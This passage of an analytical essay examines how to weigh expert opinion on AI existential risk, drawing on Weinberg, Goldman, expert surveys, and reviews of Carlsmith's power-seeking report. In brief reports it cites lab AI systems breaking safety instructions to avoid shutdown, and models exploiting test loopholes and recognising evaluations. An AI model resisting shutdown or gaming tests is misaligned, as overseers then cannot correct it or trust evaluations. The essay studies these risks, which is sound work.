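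The record since then mostly fits. A list of work by staff, affiliates and contributors, published by the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, includes papers in top-five economics journals on discounting and population decline. Both topics suit the abstract theory that Noy and Noy thought economists already did well. The list also has five economics papers on the risks and opportunities of AI, none of them in a top-five journal. The closest is Charles Jones's model of the trade-off between growth and existential risk, which appeared in a sister journal of one of the top five.

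Philosophers have been more receptive to this work. The same list has dozens of philosophy papers on longtermism and decision theory, many in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Mind*. Philosophers don't ask for large datasets, but they do want an argument that a reader can check from the text alone. An estimate of how much $1 billion of AI safety work would reduce the danger probably wouldn't meet that standard. Experts therefore examine the moral premises of strong longtermism much more than the forecasts that accompany them.

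In computer science, a method that beats its rivals on a standard test is a more obvious subject for a paper than machines nobody has built. That looks like a form of hardness bias, but commercial incentives may matter more. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and these firms largely design the safety tests for their own products.

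### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Better incentives would not help with a question that no research could settle. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

His first example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for people, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting that rise at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about eight billion mice. Even at 60 per cent confidence it would take 195 million, so although the question is clear, nobody can afford the experiment needed to answer it.

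Very unlikely events raise a similar difficulty. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year, by working out which parts would have to fail together and multiplying the failure rates. Checking this directly would require running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years, and the expected number of accidents in that time would be only one. The engineers also could not show that they had thought of every way for a reactor to fail.

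Weinberg thought other questions were trans-scientific because individual people vary too much to predict. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do, and no social science could have told him. Weinberg also counted questions about what is valuable as trans-scientific, because measurement can't settle them.

Bostrom's argument has all of these difficulties. Estimating the chance that safeguards on a superintelligence would fail is like making the reactor estimate, except that nobody has failure rates for the parts. Whether rival governments would race or cooperate may depend on a few leaders. Whether a machine's goal leaves out most of what people value is partly a moral question.

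A letter to the journal that published the essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, made the useful objection that Weinberg had confused questions the institutions of science can never answer with those they cannot answer yet. Some questions about AI have already become testable. When *Superintelligence* came out, researchers could only use thought experiments to explore whether an AI system would resist being switched off. They can now test this, and the United Nations panel reports that systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Researchers still cannot test what a system far beyond human ability would do.

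Engineers can also make an unanswerable question matter less. Nobody could say whether the permitted radiation dose was harmless, but by 1972 new reactors could keep emissions to a hundredth of the old limit or lower, much closer to zero, which every scientist agreed was safe. Weinberg recommended that scientists answer every question they could, and that public hearings with cross-examination then take up the rest. He thought scientists' most important duty was to admit the limits of the science, and he complained that neither side in the radiation dispute had been quite willing to do so.

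### Two institutes at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 so that a few people could work on such questions full-time. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom hired people for their intelligence and their willingness to work on problems with no clear method. Staff did not have to teach, and felt less and less pressure to publish in the traditional way. The institute would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract researchers to it, and then move on.

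Oxford put the Future of Humanity Institute in its Faculty of Philosophy, although the institute came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told the journalist Tom Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In late 2020 the university froze the institute's hiring. A donor offered to fund an expansion of the institute's Covid forecasts, but university procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

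A clash of disciplines probably doesn't explain all of this. A senior colleague, Owen Cotton-Barratt, had criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996, and later told him that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and denied any connection with the email.

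The Global Priorities Institute was a better test of whether a university could house this kind of work. It opened in 2018, kept to philosophy, economics and psychology, and published in ordinary journals. Ough calls it "less zany" and easier for academics to recognise. It closed too, at the end of July 2025, and its own history does not explain why. Many of its researchers' questions are still studied elsewhere, but neither institute remains to assess either argument as a whole.

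### Two international reports

Governments have tried gathering experts from many countries. The *International AI Safety Report* came out of a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI companies and civil society groups reviewed a draft, but the writers had full control over the text.

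The report classifies loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. One of its main findings is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a system is safe.

Bengio and colleagues are most useful on disagreement when they trace it to an assumption. On jobs, they contrast economists who think work may remain plentiful with others who think AI could greatly reduce wages and employment. They say much of the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people, which is an assumption an evaluator can examine. The report doesn't tally who holds which view, and its disclaimer warns that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other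 contributor.

The UN General Assembly created a panel in 2025 that, SpaceDaily reported, aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel finds that the risk of losing control of AI grows significantly as people give AI agents more independence, and that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. It adds that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this feedback loop to speed up progress, which would make loss of control more likely.

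All this supports Bostrom's claim that control looks difficult. The panel comes closest to his claim that people will get only one attempt when it remarks that mistakes are "not always reversible". It does not estimate the probability of loss of control or assess whether a single system could take over the world. It would struggle to assess a takeover because its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

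The panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus. It does so on economics, where the forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output. It records no dissent on loss of control, and does not include the subject among its examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. All 40 members may have agreed, but a member who thought the danger exaggerated could have signed without the dissent being recorded, because members affirmed only "broad" agreement with the findings and did not have to endorse every point.

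The two reports are also not independent of each other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report in its discussion of alignment risks, including loss of control. An evaluator who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not treat them as two independent sources for it.

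### Whether a field now exists

Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that no field of experts was devoted to the topics his claims concerned. Others would say that this is out of date, or was never quite right. The Global Priorities Institute described global priorities research as a field, with research agendas, workshops and a programme for training young economists. The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, that it had helped create several fields. Even Oxford, when it closed the institute, praised its contribution to an "emerging field".

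The community has certainly produced a lot of research, but a field in Ballantyne's sense also needs experts who can answer its questions reliably. Some members may well be able to do so on population ethics or the behaviour of current AI systems. Nobody has shown that any of them can reliably estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, and if Weinberg is right about very improbable events, perhaps nobody can show this.

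The other worry is that the field's members selected themselves. Suppose 1,000 academics read *Superintelligence* and 50 find it convincing. If 40 of those 50 and 5 of the other 950 take up the subject, nearly 90 per cent of these 45 specialists will accept the argument, although 95 per cent of its readers did not. The specialists' agreement would mostly reflect who chose to join the field, so it would be very weak evidence that Bostrom was right.

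Shared funding makes this worse. Open Philanthropy was the Future of Humanity Institute's biggest donor and recommended two grants worth about £2.4 million to the Global Priorities Institute. It also funds the magazine that published Ough's history of the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but denied that this was a reason to ignore it.

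But the community has not shut out its critics. David Thorstad published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* while he was a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute, and both papers attack ideas that many of his colleagues' readers valued. Self-selection also makes the opposite consensus among AI developers weaker evidence, since people who think AI is likely to destroy the world have a reason not to spend their careers building it.

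This objection applies less to the UN panel. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*), and they did not need to find Bostrom persuasive to be selected. But they have not assessed his argument as a whole, and strong longtermism is outside their remit. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

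## Choosing experts and reading surveys of their opinions

An evaluator who has found the right field for a premise will often find that people in that field disagree about it. Working out the answer personally is rarely realistic, because the experts have years of training that the evaluator lacks. Levy calls that approach "extremely unpromising". The alternative is to judge the experts instead of the issue, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to do so:

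- the arguments the rival experts give, and how they handle each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Judging the experts from outside

Anyone can check some of the statements in an expert's argument, but only specialists can check the rest. Bostrom wrote much of *Superintelligence* in plain language, so a patient reader can check more of it than of a dispute between two cancer specialists. When readers can't check the statements themselves, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one expert keeps answering the other's evidence and never gets an answer in return, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching.

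This test is biased when the subject is AI risk. People who think an argument is silly seldom spend years replying to it, so the last reply may come from its defenders simply because they care more.

Goldman sees qualifications as a form of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that the trainee has mastered what they regard as basic. Qualifications help with the narrower premises, but the highest honours in computing don't settle the larger question. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero.

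To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies similarly gain if people believe their products are safe, though they may also gain from a reputation for building something frighteningly powerful. Safety researchers depend on grants from people who think the danger is real. Goldman says evidence of bias is useful when one expert is clearly more compromised than the other, which isn't obvious in this case. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, since outsiders have trouble detecting them.

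Track records are probably the best evidence, and a novice can use them even though checking an expert's past answers seems to require expertise. Goldman's explanation is that some claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust, and so have the people that astronomer trains.

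Nobody can check a prediction of machine takeover until it is too late for the answer to help. Forecasting tournaments give some people a record on shorter-range questions, but that record is at best indirect evidence of how well they predict catastrophes. There is also no earlier generation of proven experts from whom others could inherit credibility.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains when people should trust an expert's hunches. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that hunches deserve trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain patterns a person can learn, and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, but people who pick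 stocks for the long term usually don't.

Questions about the far future fall far short of both conditions. Nobody has watched even one superintelligence emerge, and nobody alive will find out what a donation made today achieves over the next thousand years. An expert's feeling that catastrophe is "about 10 per cent likely" therefore deserves little weight beyond the reasons behind it. Some narrower premises come closer to meeting the conditions. A security researcher who attacks safeguards for a living may learn within hours whether an attack worked, so their hunch about whether a particular safeguard will hold is worth having.

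### How much agreement is worth

It is tempting to count how many experts are on each side. Goldman shows with Bayes's rule why this can go wrong. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and then expert Y turns out to believe it as well. The likelihood ratio for X's opinion has to be multiplied by a second ratio:

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) / (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

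If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the chance that Y agrees with X is 100 per cent whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time regardless of whether X is right. But if Y would agree 80 per cent of the time when X is right and only 40 per cent when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right.

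A second expert's agreement can add evidence if that expert studied the question separately or looked hard for mistakes in the first expert's reasoning. For example, a philosopher's agreement with Bostrom's argument adds something if the philosopher tried to refute it and failed, but not if they accepted it because Bostrom is clever.

Most experts are somewhere between disciples and strangers. When they give numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much the overlap costs. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. If the variance of one expert's error is *σ*², the variance of the error in their average is

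*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* experts with independent errors, it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.9 experts with independent errors (20/10.5). Adding 80 more experts of the same kind would raise that figure only to 1.98, and no number of them could raise it above 2. Four experts with independent errors would provide more information than all 100.

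Nobody has measured the correlation for experts on AI risk, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but there are reasons to think it isn't small. Many people who worry about AI have read the same few books and taken money from the same few funders, and many who aren't worried share a training in machine learning and memories of earlier hype. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make a survey of 2,778 people only about as informative as a survey of ten independent people.

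### Whom the early surveys asked

Opinion polls on machine takeover are older than most people would guess. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk, about half called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount this before reporting their own poll, which they ran in 2012 and 2013 while Bostrom was writing his book. (Müller is the same philosopher who later criticised the argument with Cannon.)

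In one survey, researchers asked four groups how things would turn out for humanity in the long run if machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
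| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom reported an overall average of 18 per cent. But 115 of the 170 replies came from conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. If they had written only to the two technical groups, the average would have been about 7 per cent.

The gap seems to come from self-selection, since people who find the big questions gripping are more likely to attend conferences about them. Self-selection also makes agreement within the community studying AI risk weaker evidence. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the gap, because many people at the philosophy conference were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The attendees may also have thought harder about the danger and understood it better, and a poll can't distinguish between that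 and self-selection.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked a different group, the fellows of a leading AI association, when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it later, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni published the results under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. But he hadn't asked whether it would be dangerous, and three quarters of those who replied expected it eventually. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being close, so these answers barely weaken it.

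### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025, two years after collecting the answers. They emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered them $50 each, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed those results as "coming soon".

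The researchers' median probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 per cent. The mean was 16 per cent, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

With 85 per cent of the researchers not replying, an obvious worry is that alarmed people were keener to take part. AI Impacts has a good answer to this. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5 per cent, so the committed worriers didn't produce that figure. (Those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9 per cent.)

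This answer creates a different problem, because some of the low-thought group could not remember ever considering the question, yet they gave the same median as everyone else. Perhaps 5 per cent is just what people say about something that seems unlikely but not ridiculous. AI Impacts replies that a person who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1. That is a fair reason to think the respondents meant what they said, but it doesn't show that they had any way of knowing the probability.

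Goldman's point about interests applies to both the respondents and the people running the survey. Respondents in industry and in universities had the same median of 5 per cent, so working for a company doesn't seem to have made much difference. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey, and AI Impacts says it had little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of work is easy to find. It is more reassuring that AI Impacts published its questions and anonymised data.

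People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave very different answers. Their median answer to a slightly modified version of the extinction question before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but self-selection probably explains a lot of it.

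Small changes in wording also had large effects within the AI Impacts survey. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. On the question about tasks, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

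The extinction questions have a similar problem. One random group estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Respondents presumably found the danger easier to imagine when the question included a specific cause.

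Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events. AI Impacts points out that researchers have seen an effect this large only once. Still, it is hard to treat 5 per cent as a measurement when the form of the question affects the answers this much.

People can also misreport a question after experts have answered it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 about researchers seeing a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question had also included permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how much of the 5 per cent is literal extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked its panellists what share of the panel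 would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress fitted best. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario, then corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

All this makes the headline number weak evidence about the actual risk. The survey is much stronger evidence against the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. AI Impacts gives countering that claim as one reason for running the survey.

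The answers about particular premises are probably more useful, since they are closer to what AI researchers know. These are the survey questions that come nearest to Bostrom's premises:

| Bostrom's premise | What the survey asked | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a superintelligence, perhaps this century | When will there be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 |
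| The first might gain a decisive advantage | Once that happens, how likely is AI that is vastly better than people at every profession within two years? | Median of 10% (60% within 30 years) |
| Almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal | No close match | – |
| Its goal may leave out most of what people value | How important is the problem that advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for, not what they want? | 54% said very important, or among the most important in the field |
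| Different agents would seek the same means | How likely is it that some leading AI systems in 2043 will take actions to gain power? | Median below an even chance |
| Control looks difficult | How likely is it that failure to control AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment? | Median of 10% |

On the whole, the researchers accepted that specifying goals is a serious problem, and they doubted that AI would advance very rapidly within two years. These answers are more informative than the 5 per cent figure because they suggest where the researchers would disagree with Bostrom. But they may be out of date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, and the researchers answered the question about gaining power before much of the laboratory work on systems that resist shutdown.

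### Whether the respondents knew the argument

A researcher may reject Bostrom's conclusion without having encountered his premises. Field tested this by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and asking the 111 who replied how well they knew various terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) A third had never heard of, or knew only the name of, the alignment problem, which is the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values.

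Respondents who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence that ignorance of the arguments is the main cause of scepticism is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. About 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in. Such people know the terms and worry about the risks, so they may account for part of this weak correlation.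 Field also had participants read a short passage, which for most was about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. If scepticism came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, reading one should have changed opinions a little more, although a single passage is very little exposure.

Experts may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 41 per cent were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a fairly standard tool in their own subject. An evaluator should therefore explain the premise to experts before asking for their opinion on it, because their opinion of the conclusion isn't worth much if they have never considered the premise.

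### Economists and philosophers on the same question

No survey like these has covered strong longtermism, but researchers have surveyed two disciplines on the closely related question of how much governments should discount benefits in the far future. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and three other economists surveyed more than 200 experts, mainly economists. The median recommended rate was 2 per cent a year, and more than three quarters of the experts found it acceptable.

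They also asked about the reasons behind the rate, which makes the survey far more useful. A standard formula for the discount rate is

discount rate = *δ* + *ηg*

where *δ* is the discount on well-being purely because it comes later, *g* is the rate at which people get richer, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they do. Suppose that *g* is 2 per cent. An economist who sets *δ* at zero and *η* at 1 gets a discount rate of 2 per cent. So does one who sets *δ* at 1 per cent and *η* at 0.5. A finance minister can treat them as agreeing. But the first accepts the premise that consequences matter equally whenever they occur, and the second rejects it.

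The experts' most common answer for *δ* was zero, which fits strong longtermism. The median was 0.5 per cent, which conflicts with it because, if the population stays constant, the entire infinite future then counts for only as much as about 200 years at full weight. Whether *δ* should be zero is a moral question, and in 2023 the same group, with Frikk Nesje as lead author, published a survey of philosophers. *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* states its main result in its title.

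That agreement may be all a government needs to decide on climate policy, but someone assessing strong longtermism also needs the experts' reasons. A survey on Bostrom's argument could copy this design by asking each expert for the probability of the conclusion and for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. Multiplying an expert's premise probabilities together and comparing the product with their probability for the conclusion would show whether the two are consistent.

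## Organising reviews, debates and prizes to find flaws

Journals normally send a paper to two or three specialists in one field. That works badly for an argument that depends on half a dozen fields, so people looking for flaws in arguments about the far future have tried other methods. They have paid for reviews, filled a journal with replies, run a forecasting tournament, had opponents work together for weeks, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million. These efforts changed few minds, but several showed where people disagree, and a couple revealed real weaknesses.

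### Paying for reviews

Journals usually keep reviews private. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published many of the outside reviews of its reports along with the author's replies, so anyone can see what the reviewers objected to.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy, which now grows by about 3 per cent a year, might grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. For most of history, he argued, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth kept speeding up. The loop broke around 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children. If AI systems could replace people in production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, and the loop could start again. Davidson found explosive growth "plausible but far from certain". He acknowledged that in the best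 expert survey he could find, every respondent was 90 per cent sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5 per cent a year.

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30 per cent growth very unlikely. He objected, among other things, to Davidson's reasoning that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent, so another tenfold rise had some precedent. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends on how slow ancient growth was. If it was 0.03 per cent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning makes 300 per cent growth look possible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Whichever figure is right, history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

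Davidson conceded that he should rely less on the argument. But he also imagined an economist in 1600 who dismissed the possibility of 3 per cent growth because growth had never risen by more than 0.3 percentage points. That economist would have been wrong, so Jones's way of reading history can mislead too.

Jones's other main objection was that AI could be superb at nearly everything while bottlenecks in the remaining tasks held growth back. Farming, for example, has become so productive that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Progress like this made food cheap, and farming shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. People then spend most of their money on whatever is still hard to produce. Similarly, self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town faster. Davidson replied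 that AI could first supply huge amounts of expert medical, legal and business advice, which needs little new infrastructure.

Another reviewer, who spent about seven hours on the material, agreed with Davidson that AI could cause explosive growth for at least a few decades. This reviewer answered "why not?" when asked whether growth could pass 30 per cent.

This is about as well as a review can go. It weakened one argument and traced much of the remaining disagreement to whether AI will do everything or only almost everything, but it didn't settle who was right. Karnofsky wrote that the larger hypothesis supported by these reports seemed to have survived the reviews, and that going into the details had strengthened his belief in it. But his foundation had chosen the reviewers and also decided what counted as surviving. At a journal, an editor who found Jones persuasive could have rejected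 the paper.

### Twelve reviewers and six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report closest to Bostrom's argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, all about the period up to 2070 and each assuming the ones before it:

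1. **Timelines:** people can build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use.
4. **High-impact failures:** some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
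5. **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** that outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy published reviews by twelve people, two of them anonymous. The reviewers in the table include the philosophers Ben Levinstein, David Wallace and David Thorstad, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. The last row gives the median forecasts of a group of superforecasters, generalists whose short-range forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate. All figures are percentages.

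| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
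| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Thorstad's overall figure is one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the risk highest, at above 77 per cent. An average of such different numbers would mean very little, but the columns show where people agreed and disagreed. Almost everyone thought there would be strong incentives to build these systems. They disagreed most about whether alignment is difficult and whether failures would grow until humanity lost power.

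The written comments explain part of the split. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose overall figure was 0.5 per cent, expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from rival AI systems, better computer security and control over computing power. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways that useful warnings might never come, and Soares doubted that anyone would respond properly if they did. A lot therefore depends on whether small disasters come before big ones, and on how people respond to the small ones.

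Garfinkel doubted the instrumental convergence claim as Carlsmith stated it, and Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for it. An evaluator should pay more attention to these two complaints about the same premise than to either reviewer's overall probability estimate.

Open Philanthropy picked some of the reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, and others came through the Global Priorities Institute. Few were mainstream machine learning researchers, although several of the report's premises are about machine learning. An academic economist also wrote a review but didn't want it made public.

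Asking reviewers to assign probabilities to an author's premises can also bias their answers, and they may never notice. Lifland complained in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith had listed the steps that must all happen for a catastrophe. If the list instead showed everything that must go right for humanity to reach a safe position, reviewers might give higher estimates of the danger.

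Superforecasters later assessed the premises through the forecasting company Good Judgment, an exercise Carlsmith described in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). They put the overall risk at only 1 per cent, even though they were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought the systems more likely to be feasible and alignment more likely to be difficult, but they expected people to contain the damage.

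The forecasters' individual answers were less consistent. One forecaster's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.4 per cent, but that person's overall estimate was 15 per cent. Another's multiply to less than 0.01 per cent, against an overall estimate of 5 per cent. Both forecasters may have forgotten that each premise assumes the earlier ones, or may have been thinking of other routes to catastrophe. An organiser should return such answers and ask the forecasters to explain the difference.

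Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. He was least willing to defer on the last premise, since whether a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. That seems right, because a good record of predicting elections doesn't make anyone an authority on ethics.

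### A symposium in a philosophy journal

The philosopher David Chalmers had already put a related argument before a much more varied group. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, he argued in three steps:

1. There will be AI of human-level intelligence before long.
2. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
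3. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

"Before long" meant within centuries and "soon afterwards" within decades. Each step held only if there were no "defeaters", his term for obstacles such as a disaster that ends research or a decision to stop it.

The journal published 26 replies in 2012, followed by a response from Chalmers. The contributors included philosophers, computer scientists, a neuroscientist, a physicist and an economist. An editor choosing two or three reviewers could not have covered so many fields.

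The economist, Robin Hanson, accepted the main prediction but thought the elaborate argument for it added little, because anyone could get the same prediction by extending historical trends. He also said that conflicts between more and less capable minds are much like the usual conflicts between generations. The objection that a whole argument adds little is useful, and a specialist checking a single premise is unlikely to raise it.

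Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom criticised one of Chalmers's supporting arguments, which, like Moravec's, inferred from evolution that engineers could produce human-level intelligence. They raised the objection about observers that Bostrom used again two years later in *Superintelligence*. They then looked for ways to rescue the argument and concluded that other evidence from evolution could answer the objection partly or completely, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Both took superintelligence very seriously, yet they found a gap in the case for it and assessed how much it weakened that case. Sympathetic readers can be good at finding such flaws because they know the argument well.

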